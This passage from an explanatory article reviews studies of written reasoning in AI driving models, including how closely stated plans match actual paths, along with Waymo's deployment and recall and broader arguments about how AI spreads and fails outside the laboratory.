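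When the two disagreed, the written plan was usually better. Wagner and colleagues fed the stated actions into a simple model of how a car moves, and this improved the scores of eight of the ten models. The exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, the two best planners, whose actual paths were better than their written plans. Alpamayo 2 carried out all its stated actions in only 14 percent of scenarios, yet it had the benchmark's top score of 5.06. (The expert driver's own actions, put through the same simple motion model, scored just 5.93.)

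Wagner and colleagues also removed the written reasoning from four models. Three then did slightly better and one slightly worse. When the researchers made the Alpamayo models' reasoning so random that it became nonsense, the paths the models planned remained largely sensible. Those paths evidently depend mostly on something other than this text, probably the camera images. An engineer investigating a crash therefore can't assume that a model's written reasoning explains what the car did.

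In nuReasoning, Huang and colleagues found a clearer benefit from reasoning during training. They trained versions of one model on the same clips, with and without notes explaining the positions of objects, the right decision and what would happen if the car did something else. The notes raised the planning score from 64.98 to 73.09, even though the model wrote no reasoning when tested. A version that wrote its reasoning before choosing a path scored 70.23, slightly below the 70.91 of a comparable version that didn't. It also took 1.7 seconds instead of 0.2, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 23 metres in 1.7 seconds.

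Training on such clips still mattered a great deal. Alpamayo 1.5, which had not trained on these clips, scored 50.45, below two conventional planners that had. Differences in cameras and vehicles may explain part of this gap. When Huang and colleagues limited work zones to 20 percent of the training clips, their best model's score fell from 73.09 to 68.12, but this limit also reduced the total training data.

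Seo and Joa ran one of the few tests in which the model's choices affected what happened next. They put Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator and adjusted how strongly its written reasoning influenced its path:

| Influence of the reasoning | Scenes passed out of 300 | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 243 | 21 |
| Normal | 252 | 13 |
| Adjusted at each step | 262 | 7 |

Removing the reasoning made the car drive worse here, but it slightly improved the planned paths in Seo and Joa's test on recorded scenes, as it had for Wagner and colleagues. Tests on recorded scenes may therefore underestimate what reasoning contributes. The differences are small, though, and each version drove each scene only once, so chance could explain part of them.

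Waymo already uses a vision-language model in its cars, but only to give hints to faster software, because it finds such models too slow and too poor at judging space to control a car directly. Its August 2026 post gave an officer's hand signals at a crash as an example of where these hints help. Three months later, Waymo recalled its fleet because cars did not always stay stopped for police directing traffic. The hints may have prevented many other mistakes, but a car that understands an officer's signal to stop must also stay stopped for long enough.

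### What driving suggests about other AI

Several writers treat driverless cars as an early example of what happens when AI leaves the laboratory. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that change will be slow. According to Prospect, they expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, partly because unusual situations delay it, as they did in driving, and partly because systems that look good in development can fail in use. Their evidence also includes hospital software for predicting sepsis. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products and getting them adopted across society, and warns that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful.

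Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains how this could slow the technology itself. Developers needed field trials to collect data for the next version of the software, so they could improve driverless cars only as fast as they could deploy them. That fits the repair loop well. But after its long delay, Waymo went from one million rider-only miles to 271 million in about three and a half years, so a slow start doesn't imply slow growth later. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, accepts that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate its overall impact.

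The automation researcher Missy Cummings is more concerned with how these systems fail. She wrote *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* for IEEE Spectrum in 2023, after working at the US road safety agency. Her slides, *Deploying AI*, list five lessons for any software that makes decisions. Three are that human errors in coding replace human errors in driving, that failures can be surprising, and that estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgment under uncertainty. The other two are that maintaining AI matters as much as creating it, and that people should consider its effects on the wider system.

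Later events support her points about maintenance and system-wide effects. An update to Waymo's predictions caused the school bus failures, and a backlog of requests stranded its cars during the San Francisco power cut. Her first lesson needs a qualification, because the new errors may be fewer than the old ones, and Waymo has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The article's count of at least 25 deaths includes both driverless cars and driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot.

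Differences between driving and other uses of AI make both arguments harder to transfer. A car can only steer, accelerate and brake, and stopping is often acceptable when the system can't determine what to do. An AI agent that writes software or handles a company's accounts can take many more kinds of action, so it could face a wider range of rare situations. But people can often check or undo its work before it does any harm, and it can spend more than a fraction of a second on a decision. Karpathy told Patel that changing software is vastly easier than changing anything physical, and that he used AI coding tools daily although they had barely existed a year earlier. Driving is therefore a better guide to AI that runs a chemical plant than to AI that drafts emails.

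Harm is also easier to recognise on the road. A collision happens at a specific time and place and usually damages a vehicle, while a security flaw in AI-written code may go unnoticed for years. American companies must report their driverless crashes to the government, and few other uses of AI have such detailed reporting rules. If another industry has no public list of failures, its AI may be reliable, or its failures may not be recorded.

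Finally, Waymo operates its own cars, so it can update the whole fleet within days or take it off the freeways. The developer of a general AI model may have thousands of business customers, each using it differently, and may not see most of its failures. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it.
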